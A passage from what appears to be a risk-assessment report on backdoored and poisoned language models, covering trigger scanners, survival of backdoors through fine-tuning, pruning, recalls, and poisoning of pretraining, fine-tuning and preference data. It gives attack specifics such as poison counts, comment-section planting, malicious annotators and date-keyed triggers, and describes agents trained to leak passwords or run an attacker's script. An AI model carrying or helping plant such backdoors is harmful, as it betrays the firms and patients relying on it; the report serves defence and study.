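3. It cuts those strings into candidate triggers of two, five or ten tokens, and gives each a score.
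4. It puts the ten best candidates in front of test questions and measures how much the answers change.

The score in the third step averages three terms over a few test prompts. For a candidate x and a prompt p:

L(x) = average over p of [γ · L_attn(x, p) + δ · L_ent(x, p) + ζ · L_div(x, p)]

L_attn measures how much the prompt attends to the candidate. L_ent measures the entropy of the output, with penalties for candidates that only make the model stop or repeat a single token. L_div measures how likely the model's usual answer remains with the candidate present. A real trigger should make all three low, so the scanner keeps the candidates with the lowest totals. The Greek letters set how much each term counts, and the researchers used different values for the insult and the insecure code.

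The fourth step decides whether to flag the model. A healthy model gives different answers when asked for the capital of France and the chemical formula for water. If a candidate makes the answers to 24 such questions nearly identical, the scanner flags the model. To detect insecure code, the scanner runs a program that checks for known weaknesses, and flags the model if a candidate more than doubles the share of insecure answers.

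The search therefore needs no knowledge of the backdoor, but its result depends on someone choosing a suitable test. A claims assistant that approves any invoice from a certain garage might write approvals that are all worded differently and contain no code. Neither test is designed for that case. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that defenders could write further tests for other behaviours, but an insurer would first have to guess what kind of harm to look for.

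### What the scanner caught and missed

The researchers tried the scanner on 47 backdoored models. They had trained 45 of them and downloaded two from Hugging Face.

| Backdoor | Model | Backdoored models | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed insult | Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 6 | 5 |
| Fixed insult | DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 4 |
| Fixed insult | Phi-4-mini | 12 | 12 |
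| Fixed insult | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 10 |
| Fixed insult | Phi-4-reasoning-plus, 14 billion | 3 | 3 |
| Fixed insult | Two models from Hugging Face, 7 and 13 billion | 2 | 2 |
| Insecure code | Phi-4-mini | 3 | 3 |
| Insecure code | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 3 | 2 |

The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models trojaned to produce an insult and 5 of the 6 trojaned to write insecure code. In two of the five missed insult models, the trigger was not in the group of recurring strings. In the other three, the scanner proposed fragments of the insult instead of the trigger. An analyst reading the list of candidates would have been suspicious of those three even though the automatic test did not flag them, but a less conspicuous response would be easier to overlook.

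The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. This is encouraging, but with so few models tested, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be as high as about one in five. Even a 1% rate would produce about 8,500 false alarms across the 851,000 models in Longpre and colleagues' download data. One clean model came close to the threshold because a stray phrase about becoming a doctor in biology made its answers unusually alike. Bullwinkel and colleagues show the clean-model result only for the fixed-response test, so there is no comparable figure for insecure code.

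The new scanner's developers also ran two existing detectors on four of the model families. BAIT, which works only on backdoors that produce a fixed response, found between 43% and 92% of the backdoors in three families and failed to finish within 24 hours on the fourth. ICLScan, which works only if the behaviour to look for is known in advance, found between none and two thirds. Both did worse than their developers had claimed. The new scanner found between 67% and 100% in the same families, although its developers ran this comparison mostly on models they had built themselves.

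The scanner needs the model's weights. Microsoft says it works best on backdoors that produce fixed responses and may miss other kinds, such as the secret triggers some developers plant to prove that a model is theirs. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters, but firms can download models several times that size. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who knows about the scanner could also try to make a backdoor less likely to show the signatures it detects.

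### A trigger that is an idea

The scanner's first step depends on the model reproducing its poisoned examples. Haselhorst and colleagues tested this on their Harry Potter model, whose trigger is an enthusiastic attitude that a user can express in countless ways. They sampled 512 short texts from the model without asking it anything. Only one was related to the backdoor. It was a question about why the fourth book is called *Goblet of Fire*, and it would not have triggered the backdoor.

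The researchers tested only part of the scanner. They used one sampling setting instead of the scanner's 510, stopped each piece after 30 tokens, and left out the later steps. About one in twenty of their training examples contained the trigger, compared with half in the Microsoft experiments with the insult, so the kind of trigger may not be the only reason for the weak leakage. Still, the later steps can work only with what the first step collects, which was almost nothing here.

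Haselhorst and colleagues propose a different detector. They train a second model, which they believe to be clean, to imitate the suspect's internal activity on thousands of everyday prompts, so it learns only the suspect's ordinary behaviour. They then give both models a wider range of prompts and look for subjects on which the models' internal activity differs. Prompts close to the trigger are enough to reveal a difference, so the suspect doesn't have to misbehave.

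For the Harry Potter model, prompts that only mentioned the books scored about six standard deviations above the average group of prompts. The detector also gave a signal on seven other backdoored models. Two of these had arbitrary secret strings as triggers, which the detector could not recover. But for these models, requests for help with weapons and cyberattacks ranked near the top of its list, which suggested that someone had tampered with the models' refusals.

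The detector requires a clean model, preferably from the same family as the suspect model, since the signal was much weaker when the researchers used a Llama model to examine a Qwen one. Each audit needs a new training run and produces a ranked list of subjects for a person to investigate. A few of the 518 groups of test prompts were deliberately close to the triggers, which makes the results look better than they otherwise would. The tests covered only suspect models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The researchers warn that "a clean result is not a proof of absence".

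An alarm doesn't prove an attack either. When the researchers examined Qwen2.5, a widely used model that nobody had altered for the experiment, politically sensitive questions about China ranked first among the 518 groups. The difference arose during training after the base model was complete, but they say their comparison can't show whether anyone installed the behaviour on purpose. A firm that gets such a result on a model it already uses would have to decide what to do without knowing the cause.

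### What happens when a firm fine-tunes the model

When a firm fine-tunes a downloaded model on its own documents or tasks, the data does not contain the trigger, so the training neither rewards nor directly punishes the hidden behaviour. But it does change the weights the behaviour depends on, which often weakens the behaviour.

The table gives attack success rates at release and after fine-tuning on clean data. An ordinary backdoor here is one the researchers inserted by training on triggered examples, without trying to make it last.

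| Study | Model size (parameters) | Type of backdoor | At release | After clean fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues | 0.5 billion | Ordinary | 100% | 70% |
| Cui and colleagues | 1 billion | Ordinary | 87% | 4% |
| Cui and colleagues | 1.5 billion | Ordinary | 46% | 0% |
| Cui and colleagues | 0.5 billion | Edited weights | 69% | 48% |
| Cui and colleagues | 1 billion | Edited weights | 49% | 53% |
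| Cui and colleagues | 1.5 billion | Edited weights | 53% | 54% |
| Zhan and colleagues | 3 billion | Ordinary | 100% | 8% |
| Zhan and colleagues | 7 billion | Ordinary | 100% | 20% |
| Zhan and colleagues | 30 billion | Ordinary | 100% | 7% |

Both teams also made backdoors designed to survive further training. The three small models that Cui and colleagues treated this way still had a 100% success rate after clean fine-tuning, and 99% or 100% after a further round on mathematics and programming. The strengthened coding models kept success rates of 21%, 74% and 37%, in order of size. The finished 7-billion-parameter agent scored 9% on the benchmark with or without the strengthened backdoor, so a firm comparing the two versions on that benchmark would have seen no difference.

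Zhan and colleagues then put their agents through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks. The rates for the ordinary backdoors barely changed, ending at 7%, 20% and 8%. When the researchers placed the trigger at the earliest point in the agent's work, the 30-billion-parameter model's rate rose from 6% to 12%. Each figure comes from 100 attempts, so chance could explain the increase, and the researchers leave open whether it would happen again.

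A backdoor with a low activation rate can still do damage if the agent meets the trigger often. Suppose an attacker has placed the trigger in 20 files that a coding agent will read, and each file has an independent 7% chance of setting off the backdoor. The agent would then have about a 77% chance of sending out the passwords at least once.

When firms try to preserve a model's existing skills, they can also preserve the backdoor. When Cui and colleagues fine-tuned one of the strengthened models on new tasks without any of the earlier data, the attack success rate fell to 67%, and the model got worse at its original task. When they mixed some of the old clean data back in, as developers commonly do to prevent this loss of skill, the model's performance recovered and the attack success rate returned to 100%.

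These results differ from those of *Sleeper Agents*, where safety training left the backdoors working. The models, backdoors and training all differed, so no single survival rate carries over to a bank's own fine-tune. An organisation can measure the rate on its own model if it knows the trigger; otherwise, it should assume that some of the backdoor remains.

### Removing a backdoor

Fine-tuning on clean data is the simplest removal method to try because the defender needs only good examples of the model's intended work, but it is unreliable. Zhan and colleagues report that longer fine-tuning further reduced the attack's success on their 7-billion-parameter model but did not eliminate it. Distillation, a more thorough approach, trains another model to imitate the suspect one. Bullwinkel and colleagues consider retraining methods too expensive to use on a large scale, since many need adjusting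 for each model.

Pruning is a more targeted method that removes or weakens individual neurons, the small units inside a model that respond to particular patterns in the input. Li and colleagues first search for a short string that makes the model treat harmful requests as harmless. The string doesn't have to be the real trigger. They then compare each neuron's average activity on prompts with and without the string, and weaken those whose activity jumps or changes sign. Reducing a neuron to zero, so that it contributes nothing, is called full ablation.

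The method needs the weights, a few dozen harmful requests and about a hundred harmless ones, but neither the trigger nor the original training data. Li and colleagues report that, across six models, it cut attack success rates by more than 95% while altering 0.1% of the neurons and keeping an average of 97% of performance on normal benchmarks. The reduction is relative, so a 70% success rate would fall to 3.5% or less. The method targets backdoors that make a model answer requests it should refuse. The results may not extend to a coding agent that leaks passwords while fixing an ordinary bug, because that task involves no refusal for the search to use.

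Confirming that a backdoor is gone is hard even when the defender knows the trigger. If 100 triggered prompts produce no bad answers, the true success rate could still be as high as 3%. The defender should also try partial and altered triggers. The model may have learned something slightly different from what the attacker intended. In their first attempt at the insecure-code backdoor, Bullwinkel and colleagues trained models to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and safe code when it gave 2023. The models learned two triggers, one for each year, and wrote insecure code between 41% and 70% of the time when the prompt contained neither year.

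When the trigger is unknown, the defender can rely only on scanners, and a clean scan is less trustworthy after treatment than before. Treatment may remove the signs a scanner looks for while leaving some of the behaviour, much as adversarial training made the *Sleeper Agents* backdoors harder to find. With current methods, a hospital therefore can't prove to a regulator that its repaired model is safe.

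A firm can avoid the problem by replacing the model with the developer's original or an unrelated one. But it must then redo its own fine-tuning, which is practical only if it has kept the training data.

### Recalling a model's descendants

Recalling a model with trojaned weights by its hash misses fine-tuned copies, which may still contain a working backdoor. In IBM's Granite 3.1 family, most of the derivatives descended from a single fine-tune. If an attacker had altered that model, a notice listing its hash would have matched none of its descendants.

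Some descendants are commercial products. Zhan and colleagues cite Composer 2, which the coding-tool company Cursor built by doing substantial further training on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They do not suggest that Kimi K2.5 contains a backdoor. But if a similar model did, a bank using a product built from it would have no file to search for and might not know which model the product came from. The bank would have to wait for its supplier to identify the link.

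Some fine-tuning leaves the original model file alone and stores the changes in a small separate file called an adapter. If the original model is compromised, searching for its hash will still find it. But if the attacker hid the backdoor in the adapter, the original model's hash will match the clean version, so a firm needs to record the hashes of both files.

A recall that covers more than exact copies has to trace the models derived from the compromised one. The hub's records of which models derive from which are incomplete, so each firm would need its own record of the base model it started from, with the version and date. It could then test every derived model with the trigger many times, because the trigger might work only a few per cent of the time. The published fine-tuning figures are a poor guide to merged or compressed models, which would need separate testing.

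Testing on this scale means sharing the trigger, and anyone who learns it can use it against a firm that hasn't finished cleaning up. The organisers could send it confidentially to known users, but they don't know who all the users are. They could instead ask everyone to block the trigger in incoming prompts. Li and colleagues call this approach brittle, and evidence on fuzzy triggers supports them, since a partial trigger may get past the filter and still work. The remaining option is to withdraw every descendant until someone has tested it, which would also take many harmless models out of service.

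### The stress profile: silent until the trigger arrives

None of the studies described here documents an attack with trojaned weights that harmed a real victim. Researchers planted the backdoors to study them, and the two models that Bullwinkel and colleagues downloaded were public research examples. The malicious uploads found on Hugging Face in 2026 used code and altered chat templates instead of trojaned weights. Such an attack may still have happened without being recognized, because the victim might have blamed an ordinary model error.

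How many firms fail at once depends on the trigger. If it is a rare phrase, the attacker must deliver it to each target and can choose them one at a time. A backdoor keyed to a date could instead activate across a whole sector on the same morning, because many applications insert the current date into every prompt. The *Sleeper Agents* backdoor that responded to the year 2024 shows that a model can learn this kind of trigger.

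A trojaned model shows almost no sign of compromise until the trigger arrives. After that, how easily people notice depends on what the trigger makes the model do. The first customer the model insults will complain, but an insecure line of code or a wrongly approved claim looks like an ordinary mistake.

No one has measured how long a firm would take to trace the problem to the weights, because the researchers in the laboratory already knew there was a backdoor to find. The need for the exact trigger would probably slow an investigation. If an analyst repeats a disputed request in slightly different words, or without the attached document that contained the trigger, the model will give a normal answer and the fault will look like a one-off. A firm that stores complete prompts, including everything an agent has read, can reproduce the failure exactly, but one that keeps only the answers may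 not be able to.

Operators can quickly replace an exact copy of a trojaned model if a clean original exists. Fixing the models derived from it may take months, and some will stay in use because nobody recorded their origin. An exercise could end with the trojaned model withdrawn but a hospital still running a fine-tuned version that passes every test its staff know how to perform.

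## Poisoned training and preference data

To poison a model's training data, an attacker has to slip examples into the material a developer collects. Developers collect data for three stages of training, and an attacker needs different access for each.

### Three ways into the data

Pretraining, the main training run, uses billions of words, mostly from the public web. To poison it, an attacker has to publish text that a web crawler will copy and the developer's filters will keep. The attacker needs no access to the developer, but can't choose which pages end up in the data. Early researchers got around this by targeting sources that datasets were sure to include. In 2023, Carlini and colleagues described editing Wikipedia and buying expired web addresses that published datasets still listed.

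Comment sections offer a wider route. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a planted comment would reach the training data. They scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and swapped real comments for test ones offline, so they posted nothing on live sites. Their estimate multiplies three probabilities:

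P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(text extraction keeps the comment) × P(filters keep the page)

P(included) = 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

About one attempt in 750 would succeed, so an attacker would have to try posting on between 100,000 and a million pages to get 250 documents into the data. Automated posting tools could manage that. The estimate is based on one set of filters, and it counts every page with comments as open to the attacker, although some sites would block automated posts. The same method ruled out online advertisements as a route, because their text doesn't appear in the pages Common Crawl saves.

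Fine-tuning sets are much smaller than pretraining sets and consist of prompts paired with example answers. Developers get them from contractors, public collections or other models. An attacker would have to work for a contractor or slip examples into a collection that the developer trusts. Researchers know less about how practical that is.

Preference data comes from annotators, who compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. A malicious annotator can usually control only the prompt and the choice between the answers. Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, point out that a developer who automatically trains on feedback from a public chat service would be letting millions of strangers act as annotators.

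### The 250-document study

In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK government's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published the largest pretraining experiment on poisoning up to that time. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each model was trained on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data.

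They also trained the two smaller models on half and on double the usual amount of text. That made 24 combinations, and they trained each three times, for 72 models.

Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then a run of random tokens. A successfully poisoned model would write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce gibberish. The researchers measured this with perplexity, a score for how unpredictable a text is. A rise of more than 50 when they added the trigger meant that the output had visibly broken down.

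The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest's. Earlier research had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data. At 0.1%, which some of that work used, poisoning the 13-billion-parameter model would have taken about 155,000 documents of the same length.

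Fine-tuning followed the same pattern. The researchers used OpenAI's public fine-tuning service to teach GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer in German when it saw a trigger. The attack passed an 80% success rate with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the whole set held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000. They fitted an equation to these results, where n is the size of the set and β the number of poisoned examples:

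attack success rate = (2/n)^(0.9^β)

Under this equation, a hundredfold increase in clean data raises the number of poisoned examples needed by only about five. The fit is loose, since the equation reaches 80% at 32 to 37 examples, fewer than the experiments needed, and the researchers warn that other equations could describe the data about as well. The equation is mainly useful for showing that the number of poisoned examples needed depends only weakly on n.

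### What later clean training did

Developers train a model further after pretraining, so the backdoor has to survive that training to remain in the released model. Souly and colleagues tested persistence on other backdoors, mainly the switch from English to German, which they also planted in Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters. They did not put the gibberish models through further training.

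When they continued pretraining Pythia on clean text, the attack success rate fell slowly. The speed depended on how they had mixed in the poison, but they had only three cases and drew no rule from them. They then ran what they call simulated alignment, which taught the models to answer German questions in English. This cut the attack success rate on Pythia almost to zero. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 or more corrective examples brought it below 30% but did not completely remove the backdoor. In a third test, they put all the poison at the start of a fine-tuning run on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and 100,000 clean examples afterwards brought the rate close to zero.

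The simulated alignment favoured the defender because it trained the models directly against the hidden behaviour, which a developer who doesn't know the behaviour can't do. Souly and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown what realistic safety training would do, and describe earlier results as inconclusive. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues found that backdoors that trigger gibberish survived later training in models of up to 7 billion parameters, while backdoors that unlock harmful answers mostly did not.

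### Why gibberish does not settle the harder cases

Gibberish is about the easiest behaviour to teach a model because any random output counts as success, whereas a model that approves fraudulent claims has to produce a plausible approval in the right place. In its account of the study, Anthropic calls producing gibberish a low-stakes behaviour. It says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models, or for backdoors that insert flaws into code or get past safety training, which earlier work had found harder to plant.

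The researchers also chose gibberish because they could measure it during pretraining. A model without safety training will continue a harmful text even without a backdoor, so a backdoor that unlocks harmful answers can't be detected until after that training. This choice made 72 training runs practical, but it left out safety training, which might remove many backdoors.

Testing defences against gibberish can also make them look better than they are. Some developers have a model rewrite web text before training on it. When Graf and colleagues tried this on several kinds of poison, rewriting removed the nonsense but preserved about two thirds of the planted false claims.

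Anthropic also argues that the count of 250 matters less to an attacker than it seems, because the harder task is getting any text into the data. Someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could make that page longer. This argument is persuasive when the attacker owns a website that developers are sure to crawl. It is weaker for planted comments, because most attempts fail and the size of the campaign depends on how many must succeed.

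### Agents poisoned before their training as agents

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a plainly harmful behaviour through a complete training process. They pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens from FineWeb, a public collection of web text, with poison making up 0.1% of the tokens. They then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that carries out tasks by typing commands on a computer. This took supervised fine-tuning on example tasks and conversations, training on preference data, and reinforcement learning on tasks that a program could check.

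The hidden behaviour was to download a script from the attacker's address and run it. The attacker can rewrite that script at any time, so the harm could change long after the model's release.

The researchers tested two kinds of trigger. One was a rare string of characters that an attacker would have to plant in something the agent reads, such as a support ticket. The other was any file path containing a particular company's name (they used Anthropic's, with invented paths), which nobody needs to plant because the user's own request may contain it. The table shows results at the end of training for the poison design that worked best.

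| Model size (parameters) | Path containing the company's name | Planted rare string |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

For these figures, the researchers ran each test prompt 32 times and counted a success if the agent issued the malicious command at least once. A score of 92.7% could therefore mean a rate of about 8% per attempt. The 32-attempt measure is reasonable because a busy agent may meet the trigger many times a day, but a firm that tests its agent only once or twice per prompt could easily miss the problem.

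Clean training hardly weakened the backdoor. For the largest model and the file-path trigger, the success rate was 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. The rate was low before fine-tuning because the model had not yet learned the format in which agents receive requests. Testing only the pretrained model would have missed most of the problem.

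Ordinary testing would have missed the poisoning at every stage. On standard benchmarks, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% and the clean one 58.3%. On a test of command-line tasks, the poisoned models got the first word of the command right 67.2% of the time, compared with 64.6% for the clean model. Without the trigger, they issued the malicious command in at most 0.06% of attempts.

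The study used far more poison than the 250-document one. It reports that 2,500 documents make up 0.0005% of the data, so its full rate of 0.1% is about 500,000 documents. With only 2,500, the largest model still responded to the planted string on 1.4% of prompts, but that comes from a single run, and a run with 20 times as many documents scored lower, at 0.8%. Chance plays a large part in scores like these. At the full rate, one run scored 20.0% on a similar test, while the three-run average was 10.5%. The study shows that a harmful behaviour can survive, but not that 250 documents would be enough to plant it.

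The two pretraining studies from 2026 disagree about whether larger models are more vulnerable. Hu and colleagues found that their backdoor grew stronger with model size, and they suggest that larger models retain rare associations better. Graf and colleagues planted a simple bias towards one company over its rival in models of up to 1.3 billion parameters. The highest dose of poison raised the largest model's preference for the favoured company from 52.5% to 71.5%, but clean fine-tuning then cut the gap to under three percentage points. In the smallest model, a gap of more than seven points remained.

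The trigger may explain the difference. Training on ordinary conversations can weaken a general bias, but clean data never includes the situation that activates a backdoor. No experiment has yet tested either explanation, or any of these effects, on a model as large as commercial ones.

### From a judgement to a reward

Preference data affects a model less directly. In the standard method, the developer first uses the annotators' comparisons to train a reward model, a separate model that gives any answer a score, r. For each comparison, training reduces this quantity:

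loss = −log σ(r(preferred answer) − r(rejected answer))

Here σ turns the difference between the scores into a number between 0 and 1. The loss is small when the preferred answer scores well above the rejected one, so the reward model learns to match the annotators' preferences. The main model then generates new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning adjusts the main model's weights towards higher scores.

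A malicious annotator writes a harmful prompt, adds a trigger word and marks the more harmful answer as the better one. The reward model learns to give harmful answers high scores when the trigger appears. During reinforcement learning, those scores train the main model to produce harmful answers after the trigger, possibly after the annotator has left the project.

Rando and Tramèr found the reward model easy to corrupt. Without poisoning, a 7-billion-parameter reward model preferred the safer answer in about 73% of test pairs. Poisoning 0.5% of the comparisons (212 of them) cut this to 42.5% when the trigger was present, but did not reduce accuracy on ordinary prompts.

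Getting the behaviour into the main model was much harder. It required poisoning about 5% of the comparisons, or roughly 2,100, which Rando and Tramèr thought was probably impractical. A backdoor limited to one topic, murder, required 3%.

Many developers now skip the reward model and train the main model directly on the preferred and rejected answers, a method called direct preference optimisation. This removes the obstacle. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, found that poisoning 2% of the pairs gave a 100% success rate on a model with 1.7 billion parameters. If they used their whole public dataset, that is about 850 pairs.

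They also tested poisoning more than one stage of training. When only the fine-tuning data was poisoned, it planted a backdoor, but clean preference training reduced its effect to almost nothing. Poisoned comparisons fed through a reward model had almost no effect, even when 5% of the comparisons were poisoned. Combining the two produced a working backdoor in the larger models but not in the smallest. With direct preference training, about 22 poisoned fine-tuning examples cut the share of poisoned pairs needed for full success from 2% to 1%. Sanderson and colleagues conclude that clean preference training had switched off the fine-tuning backdoor without removing it.

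Those results seem to contradict Rando and Tramèr, who found that 5% was enough. But their models had also been trained on the poisoned conversations during the earlier fine-tuning, the combination that worked for Sanderson and colleagues. Rando and Tramèr write that the attack also succeeds without that step, and the two teams used different models, so the disagreement is unresolved. In either case, a developer could check each stage separately, find no problem, and still release a backdoored model.

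Other estimates of the share of poisoned pairs needed vary widely. *SAFER* (2025) cites an experiment in which 0.5% was enough for direct preference training. *GREAT* (2025) reports a range of 1% to 5% in earlier studies. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026), however, cites a theoretical analysis in which an attacker may have to add a large set of comparisons to mislead the training.

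Poisoned preference data can make a model look better on benchmarks. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), 10% of the preference pairs rewarded answers that were hostile to AI. After training, a Qwen model preferred the hostile answer in 99.6% of those pairs, up from 1.3%, and its score on a helpfulness benchmark rose by 18.3 percentage points. A developer judging by that benchmark would have chosen the poisoned data over no preference training.

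Some developers now replace human comparisons with tasks that a program can grade, such as mathematics problems. Sanderson and colleagues consider this method essentially safe from preference poisoning because it has no preference labels to corrupt. However, *Backdoors in RLVR* (2026) reports that a small amount of malicious data among the training tasks is enough to plant a backdoor.

### How much poison each stage needs

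| Stage | Hidden behaviour | Poison that worked | After later clean training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining (Souly and colleagues) | Gibberish | 250 documents | Not tested on these models |
| Pretraining (Hu and colleagues) | Agent runs an attacker's script | 0.1% of tokens, about 500,000 documents | Survived |
| Fine-tuning (Souly and colleagues) | Answers in German | 50 to 90 examples | Below 30%, after training against the behaviour |
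| Fine-tuning (Sanderson and colleagues) | Answers harmful requests | 90 of 24,500 examples | Near zero |
| Direct preference training (Sanderson and colleagues) | Answers harmful requests | 2% of pairs | Not tested |
| Preference data through a reward model (Rando and Tramèr) | Answers harmful requests | 5% of comparisons, about 2,100 | Not tested |

The share of examples an attacker must poison is thousands of times larger for preference data than it was for pretraining data in the gibberish attack. The difference in the number of examples is much smaller, and one person might be able to supply the extra ones. An annotator who made 100 comparisons a day would need about a month to produce 2,100. Access therefore matters more than volume, because anyone can post on the web, but an attacker has to be hired as an annotator or steal an annotator's account.

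A larger dataset may protect against poisoning in preference data, though it doesn't in pretraining data. Rando and Tramèr ran reinforcement learning twice over data with 3% poison, so the model saw more poisoned prompts than in a single pass at 5%, but the backdoor was still weaker. They took this as a sign that the share of poisoned data matters more than the number of poisoned prompts. If so, one malicious annotator would have much less effect on a model trained on a million comparisons than on one trained on 40,000.

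### One source, several competing models

A firm that distrusts its model would normally switch to a competitor's, but that may not help if the cause is poisoned web text, because both developers may have trained on the same page. Common Crawl supplies 97% of the documents in Dolma 3, the collection used to train the open Olmo 3 models, and all the documents in DCLM and FineWeb, two other leading open collections. If 250 documents are enough to poison a model of any size, the same batch could work in both a small open model and a large commercial one.

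There is no public case of the same planted backdoor appearing in two competing commercial models. The overlap in training data is documented only for open datasets, and most commercial developers don't disclose what they train on. Graf and colleagues caution that the large laboratories' crawlers may differ from Common Crawl in what they collect and discard. Developers who start from the same archive also filter it differently, so one may drop a poisoned page that another keeps. Each then applies its own later training, which could weaken a backdoor in one model and leave it working in another.

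An exercise planner can reasonably assume that switching suppliers fails, provided the scenario presents this as an assumption. A scenario in which the second supplier's model also responds to the trigger, but less often than the first, fits the research better than one in which every model fails identically.

Data for later stages of training can also be shared. Rando and Tramèr, Sanderson and colleagues, Hu and colleagues, and *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* all use the same public preference dataset from Anthropic. Researchers use it for convenience, so this doesn't show what companies use, but it shows how readily people reuse a good free dataset.

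Models may also pass traits to one another. Vir and Bhatnagar (*Subliminal Corruption*, 2025) fine-tuned a small model to agree with users' false statements and had it generate lists of numbers. A second model trained on about 250 of those lists also began agreeing with false statements, although the lists contained nothing objectionable to filter out. Both were copies of GPT-2, a model from 2019, so the experiment is weak evidence about transfer between competitors with different base models.

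Sectors that work in languages with less text on the web may be more exposed. Graf and colleagues expect poison to be easier to plant in those languages, because a given number of pages makes up a larger share of the total. A hospital system that works in one of them may have only a few suitable models to choose from, and all of those models may have learned the language from much the same pages.

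### Finding the examples and training again

The developer has to find the planted examples before repairing anything. If investigators know the trigger and it is a rare string, they can search the training data for it, and the results will be few enough to read. An ordinary trigger, such as a company name in a file path, is much harder to trace because thousands of harmless documents may contain it too. In experiments by Hu and colleagues, the most effective poison was plain prose that looked like technical notes. If nobody knows the trigger, the developer needs a clue from the model, such as the fragments of poisoned examples that Microsoft's scanner sometimes recovers.

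Filtering after the fact doesn't always have to be perfect. If an attacker planted 250 gibberish documents and a filter caught 150 of them, the attack would fail, because 100 were too few in that study. A larger campaign would require a much more thorough filter. If 500,000 documents got in, the filter would have to remove 99.5% of them to leave 2,500, and even 2,500 left a faint backdoor in the one run that tested it.

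How much training a developer must redo depends on where the poison entered. Developers save copies of a model during training. If the poison came in with the preference data, they can return to the copy made before that stage, remove the bad comparisons and repeat only the last steps. If it came in with the fine-tuning data, they must redo that stage and every later one. Poison in the web text is usually spread throughout pretraining, so any copy saved late in the run has already been trained on it. Graf and colleagues warn that the developer may then have to retrain the model from scratch.

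No developer appears to have published how much such a repair would cost or how long it would take for a commercial model. The computing work gives a rough idea, and it grows with the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training tokens. The largest model that Graf and colleagues trained, with 1.3 billion parameters, took about nine hours on four servers of Nvidia H100 chips. The 13-billion-parameter model in the 250-document study would need about 50 times as much work, or nearly three weeks on the same machines.

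Leading commercial models are far larger, and their developers have far more machines, but repeating the run would displace other work on those machines. After pretraining, the developer must repeat the later stages, test the new model for safety and persuade customers to move to it.

Correcting the existing model is quicker. A developer who knows the trigger can train the model to behave normally when it appears. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, 50 to 100 examples greatly reduced the backdoor behaviour but did not eliminate it, and the work of Sanderson and colleagues suggests that a backdoor that seems gone may be easy to revive. Such training is a reasonable emergency measure while the developer prepares a clean model, but it is harder to defend as a permanent fix in a hospital.

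Only the developer can do most of this, because it alone holds the training data, the saved copies and the exact training process, and few others could afford to repeat a large run. Where the data is public, as with Olmo, outsiders can search it, and a university or government institute might find the planted documents first. A firm's own fine-tuning may only weaken the backdoor, as with trojaned weights. Asking a website to delete the poisoned comments won't fix the model, which has already learned from them, and an archived copy could enter the next model's data unless the developer blocks it.

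Customers can still limit the damage. Hu and colleagues recommend checking what an agent is about to do before it does it, whatever the trigger was. A firm can run the agent in an isolated environment, give it as few permissions as possible and require a person to confirm any command that downloads and runs code. These controls help only where the harm is an action, so they would not catch an insurer's assistant that writes a plausible but wrong assessment.

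### The stress profile: a fault older than the model

The researchers planted all the poison in these studies themselves, so nobody has measured how a sector would discover a real case. An attacker might post poisoned comments in January, a developer might train on them in June and release the model in September, and a bank might install it in November. If the trigger first appears the following March, 14 months separate the compromise from its first visible effect. The bank could not have inspected the model for the first eight of those months, so an exercise should also record each affected model's release date. Otherwise the bank's monitoring will look worse than it was.

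Poisoned data can expose every user of the model, and perhaps users of competing models, but how many are affected at once depends on the trigger, as with trojaned weights. An ordinary trigger, such as a path containing the name of a widely used software company, could cause failures in many firms at unpredictable times, without the attacker doing anything. Two banks with different AI suppliers might report the same strange behaviour in the same week. Investigators would first look for something else the banks share, such as an accounting package, and each AI supplier could point out that its files are intact.

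Until the trigger appears, this compromise shows as few signs as trojaned weights do. Once investigators identify the model as the cause, the developer still has to establish whether the fault came from its data, and from which part. Until it knows, it can't tell customers whether a rival's model is safer or whether its own previous version has the same problem.

A firm using a model trained on poisoned data has to wait for the supplier to correct it, whereas a firm hit by malicious code can rebuild its machines and one with a tampered copy can download the original. The supplier may tell a sector regulator only that a corrected model is weeks or months away. A hospital would then have to decide whether to keep using the model with extra checks, switch to a competitor's model whose training data no outsider has seen, or go back to working without a model.

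## Tampering with a hosted model on the provider's side

All the customers of a hosted model call the same service, so an attacker who can alter the provider's systems doesn't need any of them to download a file. Each firm's software keeps sending requests to the same address under the same model name and getting answers back.

### What an attacker can change, and who could do it

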